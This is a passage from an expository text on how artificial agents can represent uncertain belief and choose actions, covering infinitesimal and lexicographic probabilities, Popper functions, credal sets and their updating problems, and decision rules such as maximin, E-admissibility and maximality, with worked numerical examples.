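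The exception matters more in games, where players may see each other's moves exactly and have ruled some of them out. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, models cautious players who exclude no strategy but treat some as infinitely more likely than others. A player may treat every strategy in a certain set as infinitely more likely than the rest until her opponent makes a move that no strategy in the set allows. Her infinitesimal probabilities then determine what she believes. If she had instead given the opponent making that move by accident a probability that was not infinitesimal, she would attribute the move to an accident.

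### A conclusion known in advance

Infinitesimal likelihoods can also cause trouble when the hypotheses have ordinary priors. Pruss bases an objection on an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins. A number comes from one of two sources, each with probability 1/2. Source A tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and reports the number of tosses, so n has probability 2^-n. Source B is the fair lottery on the whole numbers.

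Suppose the number is 20. It had probability 2^-20 under A and 1/α under B, so the agent becomes almost certain of A. Any other number would have had the same effect, so the agent starts with probability 1/2 for A but knows that it will soon be almost certain of A. It would sell for 50 cents a bet that pays a dollar if A is the source, then buy it back for 99 cents, losing 49 cents whatever the number is.

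*Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* replies that Pruss's argument depends on conditionalization, and disputes the use of that rule in such cases. An artificial agent that adopted this defence would need another rule for learning. Limited sensors avoid the problem more simply. If a display shows numbers up to 999 and otherwise reads "overflow", source B almost always produces an overflow and source A almost never does. The agent can then learn which source it faces, and it no longer knows beforehand which answer it will reach.

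### Actions that are otherwise tied

Let H be a hypothesis with probability ε, and suppose an agent can choose between two actions with finite payoffs.

| | Payoff if H is false | Payoff if H is true | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10ε |
| Action B | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 + 999,990ε |

The agent picks B. But if B costs 0.01, its expected utility falls to 9.99 + 999,990ε, and the agent picks A, because 0.01 is larger than any ordinary multiple of ε. Raising the million to any other finite number makes no difference. With a small real probability in place of ε, a large enough prize would eventually justify the cost. (Infinite payoffs are another matter, since an infinite number times an infinitesimal can be anything from infinitesimal to infinite.)

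When payoffs are finite, infinitesimal probabilities affect the choice only if the real-valued expected utilities are exactly equal. The agent won't pay a cent to guard against a disaster with infinitesimal probability, or to test whether H is true if the most it could gain from the test is finite.

Exact ties are rare when an agent estimates its expected utilities from data, but they arise when two actions have the same results under every hypothesis of ordinary weight, as A and B do before the charge. Vallentyne's *Standard Decision Theory Corrected* (2000) describes a prize of a million dollars that an agent wins if any of a thousand states occurs, out of infinitely many equally probable ones. With real-valued probabilities, the prize has an expected value of zero, the same as winning nothing. If each state has infinitesimal probability 1/α, the expected value is 10^9/α, and an agent will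 take the prize if it is free.

### Ranked probability distributions

An agent can break ties in this way without using infinitesimal numbers. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives the agent an ordered list of ordinary probability distributions. The agent compares two actions by their expected utilities under the first distribution. If these are equal, it uses the second, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second.

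Their example is a die that might come to rest on an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces 1/6, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. At exactly 1, the bets tie on the faces, and the agent prefers the second because it also pays on edges. No value of v makes the agent indifferent, which ordinary expected utility theory doesn't allow.

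Suppose the agent then learns that the die did not land on a face. It discards any distribution that gave this evidence probability zero and conditionalizes the rest. The second distribution is now first, so each edge has probability 1/12. If every state has positive probability in at least one distribution on the list, at least one distribution will always remain.

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, interprets one kind of list as a ranking of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent relies on the first hypothesis until it observes something that has probability zero under it, and then moves to the next. If "fair coin" comes first and "always heads" second, the agent still relies on "fair coin" after a hundred heads in a row, because their probability under that hypothesis is 2^-100, which is small but not zero. An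 agent with an infinitesimal prior on "always heads" fails to learn for the same reason.

A list of two distributions can be converted into a single one with infinitesimal probabilities by giving each event its probability under the first plus ε times its probability under the second. Blume and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities can represent the same preferences as such a list, provided every state has positive probability under at least one distribution in the list. With infinitely many states, Halpern shows that infinitesimal probabilities are more general. For a designer with a finite model, a short list of ordinary distributions is easier to store and leads to the same choices.

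### Starting from conditional probability

Popper functions, which Easwaran prefers to infinitesimals, define the plain probability of A as its probability given something certain. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2016) lists the rules. Anything has probability 1 given itself. Given any possible condition, probabilities obey the usual laws, with the sum rule for finitely many events. The probability of "A and B" given D is the probability of A given D, times the probability of B given "A and D". If two conditions are each certain given the other, everything has the same probability given either.

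Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability, because it can be clear even when the condition has probability zero. For example, the probability that a dart hit the midpoint, given that it did, is surely 1.

In the earlier coin example, a Popper function can give "alternate" a plain probability of zero and still give it probability 1 after heads followed by tails. But when the evidence has positive probability, the third rule reduces to the usual ratio, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero.

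Brickhill and Horsten prove that every Popper function is infinitely close to some regular infinitesimal probability function of the kind Benci and colleagues defined, and vice versa. Infinitesimal probabilities allow finer comparisons than Popper functions do. Halpern gives an example with two states and two probability distributions, where the second distribution is used only to break ties in expected value under the first. The first distribution gives each state probability 1/2, and the second gives the first state probability 1. The agent slightly prefers a dollar bet on the first state to the same bet on the second, but any increase in the prize for the second reverses this. No conditional probabilities on those two states produce the same preferences.

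Some philosophers hoped to recover finer comparisons by other means. De Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran all wanted a possible event to count as more likely than an impossible one, even if both have probability zero. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, examines three rules from their work. A is less likely than B if and only if:

- A has a lower probability than B, or A is a proper part of B;
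- A has a lower probability than B, given that at least one of them happens; or
- "A without B" has a lower probability than "B without A", given that exactly one of A and B happens.

His counterexample is a random point between 0 and 1. The intervals from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9, both including their endpoints, have equal length, so they should be equally likely. If every possible point adds to an interval's likelihood, removing the point 0.2 from the first interval makes it less likely than the second. But both still have probability 0.1, neither contains the other, and each has probability 1/2 given that the random point is in one of them. The third rule gives the same result as the second because the intervals don't overlap, so none of the rules ranks the first interval as less likely.

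Thong leaves open that a fourth rule might work. One could also keep only half of a rule, so that a lower conditional probability implies "less likely" but not the converse. Infinitesimal probabilities handle the counterexample, because removing a point from the interval lowers the interval's probability by an infinitesimal amount. The counterexample is a problem for anyone who wants real-valued probabilities to determine every comparison. It matters less to an agent that bets, since the missing point affects its choice only if the two bets have exactly the same price and prize.

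### Different infinitesimals, same choices

Pruss's rescaling keeps the real part of every probability and doubles the infinitesimal part. He proves that after the agent learns any evidence with positive probability, the original and rescaled priors still rank all bets with finite real payoffs in the same order. The conditional probabilities differ by at most an infinitesimal. In the two-action table, the expected utilities become 10 − 20ε and 10 + 1,999,980ε, so the agent still picks B. After heads and then tails, the probability of "alternate" is 2ε/2ε, which is still 1.

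Bottazzi and Katz object in *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) that such rescaled probabilities are external. This is a good reason for a mathematician to avoid them, but an agent that only compares expected utilities needs arithmetic and an ordering, and the rescaling preserves the order of its options.

The result covers only changes that rescale all the infinitesimal parts together. Suppose the agent also considers "heads once, then tails forever". If this and "alternate" both have prior ε, each has probability 1/2 after the agent sees heads and then tails. If the new hypothesis has prior ε² instead, "alternate" is almost certain, and the agent will bet differently on the third toss. The designer still has to choose the ratios between infinitesimal priors, because these ratios can determine ordinary probabilities once the other hypotheses have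 failed.

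## Representing belief by a set of probability distributions

With either ordinary or infinitesimal priors, a designer must choose exact weights, or at least exact ratios, even when nothing favours one choice over another. The alternative is to give the agent a set of priors. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a credal set, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of inference on the idea in 1991.

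The set must be closed and convex. A closed set contains its own limits, so every event has a lowest and a highest probability among the members, called its lower and upper probabilities. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The lower expectation of a quantity is the smallest expected value that any member gives it.

The pump controller's probability that the pump is failing ranges from 0.05 to 0.3. Each distribution in the set assigns "sound" and "failing" probabilities that add up to 1, so the controller's lower probability for a sound pump is 0.7 and its upper probability is 0.95. The expected utility of running the pump ranges from −8 to 7, and these endpoints are its lower and upper expectations.

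Walley interpreted the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price the agent would pay for it, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. At prices between the two, the agent neither buys nor sells. An agent with a single prior has only one price for each gamble, so it must find at least one side of every bet acceptable, however little it knows.

The intervals omit some of the information in the set. Suppose an agent puts the probability of snow on New Year's Day between 0.1 and 0.4, and that of heavy snow between 0.05 and 0.3. The intervals overlap, but every distribution in the set makes snow more probable than heavy snow. Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that whatever holds for every distribution in the set holds for the agent, so this agent is definitely more confident of snow than of heavy snow.

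The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains why not everyone accepts that the set should be convex. Suppose two advisers agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. A convex set that includes both advisers' distributions must also include their average, which gives each event a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the average treats the events as dependent. But adding averages to the set never lowers the smallest expected value or raises the largest, so an agent that uses only those two numbers can ignore the problem.

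### Two coins with the same probability

An agent with a single prior will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin it knows nothing about and for one it has seen land heads in 250 of 500 tosses. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which is even in both cases, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a belief should reflect both. Elga quotes him in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* as saying that someone with incomplete evidence should "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". On Joyce's view, the agent's probabilities of heads for the unknown coin should range from 0 to 1.

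Symmetry is also a poor guide to probabilities outside simple cases. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of marbles whose colours the agent knows nothing about. Symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2 for black if the possibilities are divided into "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are divided by the eleven basic colour words of English.

Defenders of single priors reply that the agent would respond differently to more tosses of each coin. If it starts by treating all biases as equally likely, one head raises its forecast for the unknown coin from 0.5 to 0.67, while one more head raises its forecast for the well-tested coin only to about 0.501. This captures the difference in the weight of evidence, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it can't justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin, because expected utility depends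 only on the forecast, which is 0.5 for both.

The width of the interval isn't a reliable measure of the weight of evidence either. Two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about a coin's bias supply evidence but leave the interval wide. Joyce himself describes a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner with the opposite bias. If a coin is drawn at random from the bag, the probability that it lands heads should be exactly 0.5, even though nobody has tossed it.

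Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to the interval from 0 to 1 itself. An agent knows that one urn contains only green marbles and knows nothing about the colors in a second urn. It should be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if its probability of green from the second urn runs from 0 to 1, some distribution in the set gives green probability 1 for both urns. Excluding 0 and 1 from the interval doesn't solve the problem. If the first urn instead holds a million marbles, all green but one, some distributions will still give green a higher probability from the second urn. Rinard adds that any narrower interval needs endpoints, and the agent's ignorance gives no basis for choosing them.

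This seems to be a strong objection to using 0 and 1 as the endpoints, but a weak one to using sets of distributions in general. A designer can accept slightly arbitrary endpoints if later evidence makes them unimportant.

### Updating every member

The standard update applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately and discards any that assigned the evidence probability zero. In the pump example, one alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 8 in every distribution.

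| Alarms | Probability of failure | Expected utility of running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 0.30 | −8 to 7 |
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.77 | −36 to −8 |
| 2 | 0.77 to 0.96 | −48 to −36 |
| 3 | 0.96 to 0.995 | −50 to −48 |

After one alarm, the probabilities of failure in the set span a wider interval than before, but shutting the pump down is now the better choice under every distribution. The interval narrows with more alarms.

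Other rules exist. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that updating a set requires a judgement about which rule to use, because competing rules often lead to incompatible conclusions. (The infra-Bayesian rule, for hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, also keeps track of how probable each member made the evidence.)

### Dilation

An agent's precise probability for a hypothesis can become imprecise after an experiment, whatever the result. Statisticians call this dilation, and the philosopher Roger White made it a well-known objection to credal sets.

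In his example, the agent knows little about a claim, but someone else knows whether it is true. That person writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

Suppose the agent's probability for the claim runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and let q be the probability that one distribution in the set assigns to it. The claim faces up if it is true and the coin landed heads, or if it is false and the coin landed tails. Under this distribution, the probability that the claim faces up is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, and the probability that it faces up and the coin landed heads is q/2. The probability of heads given that the claim faces up is therefore (q/2)/(1/2) = q. So once the agent learns that the claim faces up, the probability of heads, which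 was 0.5 under every distribution, runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

If the negation had faced up, each member's probability of heads would have moved to 1 − q, which also ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent therefore knows before looking that its probability of heads will spread to that range. White argues that an agent that knows what its belief will be should already have that belief, and that the probability of heads for a fair coin should still be 0.5.

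Mahtani presents a reply that makes this less strange. If the claim were "you have just won the lottery", seeing it face up would be excellent evidence that the coin had landed tails. For every member except the one with q = 0.5, what the agent sees is evidence about heads, but the agent doesn't know whether it favors heads or tails. The two possible outcomes also leave the agent with different sets, even though the intervals match. Members that assign the claim a probability above 0.5 also assign heads a probability above 0.5 when the claim faces up, and below 0.5 when the negation does.

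I.J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent with a single prior. Dilation means this result can fail for an agent with a set of priors. Before looking, an agent that values bets by their worst case would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, but after looking it would pay only 20 cents. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the "Problem" of Dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider avoiding this by either changing the update rule or excluding the sets that dilate. In White's example, a designer could prevent dilation by setting q to exactly 0.5, but the reason for using a set was to avoid such unsupported precision.

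### Belief inertia

An agent with a credal set can also learn nothing from the evidence. In another of Rinard's examples, either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and the agent's probability for "all green" runs from 0 to 1. If someone draws four billion marbles, replacing each one, and all are green, the agent's probability for "all green" still runs from 0 to 1.

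One member of the set started with a prior of zero for "all green", and updating can never raise a probability of zero. The problem remains even if the agent discards the members that start at exactly 0 or 1. Each green marble raises the probability that every remaining member assigns to "all green". But for any low probability above zero, some member started so far below it that it has only now reached that value.

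A coin shows the same problem with less extreme members. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a coin's bias with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The numbers a and b work like imaginary heads and tails that the agent has already seen. The forecast for heads is a/(a + b), and each real toss adds 1 to a or b. The total s = a + b is the strength of the prior. If the starting forecast is t, then after h heads in n tosses the forecast is

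(h + s × t) / (n + s)

Suppose the set contains Beta priors of every strength, and the coin lands heads in 250 of 500 tosses. Beta(3800, 200) initially gave heads a probability of 0.95. Its 4,000 imaginary tosses outweigh the 500 real ones, so it now gives 0.9. Stronger priors give 0.99 or 0.999, and others give probabilities just as close to 0, so the interval still covers everything between 0 and 1.

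Vallinder proves that limiting the starting forecasts doesn't solve this. If they all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, every value between those limits remains a possible forecast after any finite amount of data, because the set includes priors too strong for that data to move much. He suggests that limiting the ratio of a to b would restore learning, but this contradicts his own theorem, because it limits only the starting forecast. A limit of 19 to 1, for example, still allows strong priors such as Beta(3800, 200).

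Joyce accepts inertia: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." Lassiter (2019) answers in *Representing credal imprecision* that everyone begins life ignorant of nearly everything, so on this view almost none of our beliefs would be rational. Vallinder reaches a similar conclusion by asking what the set should contain before any evidence arrives. If it must contain every prior that the evidence doesn't exclude, it will give almost every factual claim an interval from 0 to 1, and inertia will affect far more than beliefs about coins.

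Stubborn priors are a problem for single-prior agents too. But a permissive theory of single priors allows an agent to adopt a stubborn prior without requiring it to, and enough data will bring any given Beta prior close to the truth. Joyce's theory requires the agent to include all the stubborn priors in its set, and no amount of data brings all of them close to the truth.

### Limiting the strength

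Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of credal sets. One way to avoid it is to fix the strength s and let only the starting forecast t vary, which Bradley describes as ignoring the stubborn. If s = 2 and t ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, then after 7 heads in 10 tosses the forecast ranges from 7/12 to 9/12. After n tosses, the interval is at most s/(n + s) wide, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

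So the agent can start with a probability interval of nearly 0 to 1 and still learn. It failed to learn in the earlier examples because there was no limit on how much evidence it could take to shift the distributions in the set.

But someone has to choose s:

| Strength s | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.699 to 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
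| 10 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.693 to 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.06 to 0.97 | 0.636 to 0.727 |

The evidence about an untossed coin doesn't favour s = 2 over s = 10. Vallinder presents this as a dilemma in which the set can't learn without extra restrictions, but goes beyond the evidence with them, as a single prior does. Lassiter makes the same complaint about Walley's 1996 method, which has one free parameter.

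The argument from respect for the evidence fails, or at least can't support the sets that allow learning. A designer may still reasonably prefer a bounded set, because choosing s is a smaller commitment than choosing a whole prior, and the effect of s is easy to calculate. But that advantage depends on the Beta family. Under every prior in that family, the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so an agent using these priors can't learn that a coin strictly alternates.

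### Discarding members that predicted badly

Another repair is to replace ordinary conditioning with alpha-cut updating, which discards every distribution in the set that gave the evidence less than some fraction α of the highest probability any of them gave it. Ordinary conditioning discards a distribution only if it gave the evidence probability zero, so it keeps one that gave it 10^-100. Cattaneo shows in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* that this kind of discontinuity can make conclusions fragile.

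In Rinard's urn with α = 0.5, a member with prior q for "all green" assigns a probability of q + (1 − q)/10 to drawing a green marble. The highest such probability is 1, so the agent keeps the members that assign at least 0.5, which are those with q of at least 0.44. After the agent conditions on a green marble, the probability of "all green" ranges from 0.89 to 1, and after a second green marble it ranges from 0.99 to 1. An agent with a single prior of 1/2 would have reached 0.91 and then 0.99. Choosing α therefore has much of the effect of choosing a prior.

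Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) object in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that alpha-cut can discard distributions on too little evidence. With α at 0.75 and a very wide starting set, a single head makes the agent discard every distribution on which the coin is fair. A lower α can prevent this but still make the agent reject a fair die after one roll, because each face has a probability of only 1/6. For any α, if a lottery has enough tickets, the agent will reject the hypothesis that it is fair after one draw.

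They also find that an agent with α at 0.75 can get stuck. After one head, its interval for the probability of heads on the next toss runs from 0.75 to 1, and 199 more heads don't change it. This happens if the agent applies the rule to each toss separately, because a distribution that always gives heads a probability of 0.75 then keeps passing. If the agent applied the rule to the whole record, it would discard that distribution for giving 200 heads a probability of only about 10^-25.

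Their version also cuts the set separately for each bet. After three heads and a tail, the agent gives heads a probability of at least 0.74 and tails at least 0.72. It will buy a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, paying $1.20 in total to win $1. Cutting the set once, using the whole record, would prevent this too. But the agent would still be too quick to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and an alpha-cut agent can still make a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss.

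### Calibrating to frequencies

The philosopher Henry Kyburg took probabilities directly from observed frequencies. If an agent knows only that 60% to 70% of swans are white, its probability that a particular swan is white is the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. If it learns that the swan is Australian and that almost no Australian swans are white, it uses the statistic for Australian swans instead.

Peden and colleagues represent an agent's belief about a coin's chance of heads with a confidence interval, which excludes any value that would make the observed tosses too improbable. The agent can start with the full interval from 0 to 1 and still learn, because it has no priors that evidence would barely change. But it must choose a confidence level, which determines how improbable the tosses must be under a value to exclude it. After one head, a 50% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 1, while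 a 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 1.

The following table compares forecasts for the next toss. The wide set has a strength of 100 and starting forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. The alpha-cut figures use the same set with α at 0.75, and the calibration figures use 50% intervals. The alpha-cut and calibration figures come from Peden and colleagues.

| Method | 1 head in 1 toss | 146 heads in 292 | 292 heads in 292 |
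|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Wide set | 0.020 to 0.990 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.747 to 0.997 |
| Bounded set, s = 2 | 0.333 to 1 | 0.497 to 0.503 | 0.993 to 1 |
| Alpha-cut | 0.743 to 0.990 | 0.469 to 0.625 | 0.748 to 0.997 |
| Calibration | 0.250 to 1 | 0.479 to 0.521 | 0.995 to 1 |

Calibration looks good here, and in Peden and colleagues' betting simulations it was the only set-based method that did as well as the single prior. But it violates conditionalization, so it too is open to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. It also needs a relevant frequency. An agent that wonders which program describes its environment can't count how often environments follow each program, so calibration would let the probability of each program be anything from 0 to 1.

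### One distribution over distributions

Lassiter proposes keeping the set of distributions but giving each one a probability. The agent then has a hierarchical prior, a single distribution over distributions, and ordinary conditionalization shifts probability towards the distributions in the set that predict well.

Suppose the agent divides its probability equally between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(3800, 200). Its first forecast for heads is the average of 0.5 and 0.95, or 0.725. The coin then lands heads in 250 of 500 tosses. That number of heads had a probability of 1/501 under Beta(1, 1) and less than 10^-100 under Beta(3800, 200). Almost all the agent's probability therefore moves to Beta(1, 1), and the forecast becomes 0.5. A credal set with the same two members would give a range of forecasts from 0.5 to 0.9 after the same tosses.

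A hierarchical prior can also represent the weight of evidence. Lassiter compares a match between two unknown football teams with one between teams that have each won 15 of their 30 meetings. His model gives each team an even chance in both matches, but its distribution for the difference in the teams' performance is much narrower in the second.

A hierarchical prior is probably the best repair for an agent that only has to predict. It is still arbitrary, since someone must choose the weights on the members, and a member with weight zero stays at zero. Lassiter accepts this, arguing that no method can learn without assumptions. A hierarchical prior also doesn't let the agent prefer the well-tested coin in a single bet, because expected utility averages over all the layers, and the average for both coins is 0.5.

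### Scoring an interval

Scoring forecasters is a good way to compare them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster thinks rain has a probability of 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that she minimizes her expected score only by reporting her actual probability.

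Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. The difficulty arises even in the simple case where we extend the Brier score to allow "0 to 1" as a forecast for the chance of rain, and treat rain and no rain alike.

- If "0 to 1" scores 0.3 either way, a forecast of 0.5 always beats it, because that scores 0.25 either way.
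- If it scores 0.25, nothing distinguishes it from a forecast of 0.5.
- If it scores 0.2, a forecaster whose probability is exactly 0.5 does better by pretending to have no idea.

Joyce holds both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that beliefs should sometimes be imprecise. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

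The argument assumes that a score is a single number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome. One answer could be to let the score also depend on how someone will use the forecast, since a user who plans for the worst case needs the lower probability, not the average. Another is to report accuracy and precision separately. But a score that only penalizes intervals for missing the truth would not work, because "0 to 1" would always get a perfect score.

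### Credal sets in machine learning

Researchers in a field sometimes called epistemic AI apply the same idea to neural networks. One method is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat their outputs as members of a credal set. Suppose three networks put the probability that one scan shows a tumour at 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, and the probability for another scan at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.7 for both scans, but the interval is wider for the second, which is a useful warning. A narrow interval is less informative, because networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake.

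A credal classifier can also name several labels when the members of its set don't agree on one, which again raises the problem of how to score it. Discounted accuracy, a common measure, gives full credit for naming only the right label and half credit for naming two labels that include it. When there are two possible labels, a classifier that names both therefore scores 1/2 every time, and one that guesses between them at random averages 1/2. To rate the cautious classifier higher, the scorer has to prefer a certain 1/2 to an even chance of 0 or 1.

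## Choosing actions with a set of probability distributions

An agent with a single prior takes the action with the highest expected utility. With a credal set, each action has a range of expected utilities, and when the ranges of two actions overlap, the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three such rules on a small example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Restated in terms of money, the example has a coin whose probability of heads is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the agent can choose a dollar if the coin lands heads, a dollar if it lands tails, or a certain 40 cents.

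| Option | Expected value if heads has probability 0.25 | If 0.5 | If 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bet on tails | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Certain 40 cents | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality

A maximin agent picks the action whose lowest expected value across the set of distributions is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preference in 1989. Each bet's lowest expected value is 25 cents, so the agent takes the 40 cents.

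Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an action if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. The bet on heads is best when the probability of heads is above 0.5, and the bet on tails is best when it is below 0.5. At least one of the bets always has an expected value of at least 50 cents, so the certain 40 cents is never best. E-admissibility therefore permits either bet but not the certain 40 cents, which maximin picks.

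Walley's rule, maximality, forbids an action only if a single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The 40 cents is worth more than the bet on heads at one end of the range and less at the other, and the same is true of the 40 cents and the bet on tails. No option has a higher expected utility than another under every distribution, so maximality permits all three.

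The last two rules agree if the agent can randomize. Suppose it tosses a second coin, known to be fair, to decide which bet to take. This plan is worth 50 cents whatever the first coin's bias, so it beats the 40 cents under every distribution, and maximality now forbids taking the 40 cents too. Schervish and colleagues cite Walley's result that the two rules permit the same actions if the credal set is closed and every mixture of actions is available. A maximin agent also prefers to randomize. But if the fair coin selects the bet on heads, its worst-case expected value is 25 cents again, and the agent would then swap the bet for the 40 cents.

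Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that E-admissibility and maximality also agree when there are only two actions. Before any alarm, both rules permit the pump controller to run the pump or shut it down, while maximin requires the controller to shut it down. After one alarm, all three rules require the controller to shut it down.

Troffaes also gives an example with six actions, in which maximin selects one, E-admissibility permits three and maximality permits four. He notes that narrowing the credal set can remove actions from the lists that E-admissibility and maximality permit, but cannot add any. Maximin usually selects a single action even if the agent knows nothing, so its result doesn't indicate how much the agent knows. The rules also differ in how much computation they require. With 100 actions, checking for maximality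 requires solving up to 9,900 small optimization problems, while finding the E-admissible actions requires solving 100 slightly larger ones.

The usual argument for maximin is that it explains a pattern of choices that no single prior can produce. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires blue to be more probable than red.

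A maximin agent has both preferences. It prefers to bet on red because red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while the lower probability of blue is 0. It prefers "not red" because that has a probability of exactly 2/3, while the lower probability of "not blue" is 1/3. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses a version with two urns to motivate maximin for agents that learn from repeated bets. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people choose this way because they are used to bets that the other side can rig, and they apply a habit that makes sense for those bets to one where it doesn't.

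Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the three rules can require an agent to take bets that together guarantee a loss. Each rule requires the agent to take a bet over no bet only if every distribution in the set gives the bet a positive expected value. Under any one of those distributions, the expected values of all such bets add up to a positive number, which couldn't happen if the bets together lost money in every case. But the agent can still turn down a sure gain.

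### Elga's two bets

Elga builds his argument for single priors on such a case. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money and knows somebody will offer it bet A and then immediately bet B. It will learn nothing about the weather in between. Its probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8.

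| Bets taken | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.50 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.50 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single prior takes A if its probability for H is below 0.6, and takes B if it is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent never refuses both bets. An agent with the credal set may refuse A, because some of its distributions give A a negative expected value, and it may refuse B for the same reason. If it refuses both, it gets nothing, although taking both would have earned $5 for certain. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities.

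He considers several ways for the agent to avoid this. One is to bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. The most it would pay for a ticket worth $100 if H is true would then be exactly $45. But evidence too vague to support an exact probability seems not to justify such an exact price either.

Sarah Moss pointed out a worse problem with the midpoint rule. An agent that follows it may not bet like any agent with a single prior. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and the credal set contains three distributions, each giving a different horse 0.6 and the other two 0.2, along with all weighted averages of these three. Each horse's probability then ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, with a midpoint of 0.4. An agent that values each ticket separately would pay 39 cents for a ticket on each horse that pays $1 if that horse wins, spending $1.17 in total to get back $1.

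Another proposal is that acting narrows the set of distributions. After refusing A, the agent would keep only those that favoured refusing, which give H a probability of 0.6 to 0.8. It would then take B. Elga objects that this lets an agent's choices change its beliefs without any evidence. A man unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.

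### Planning ahead, choosing a policy or accepting the result

Elga originally thought that maximin also allowed the agent to refuse both bets. It does if the agent considers each bet in isolation, since A could have an expected loss of $5 and B one of $7.50. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts a correction from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, which applies if the agent looks ahead. If it has taken A, it will take B, because adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B. The agent is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing when it decides on A, so it takes both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not shown that imprecise agents fail his test.

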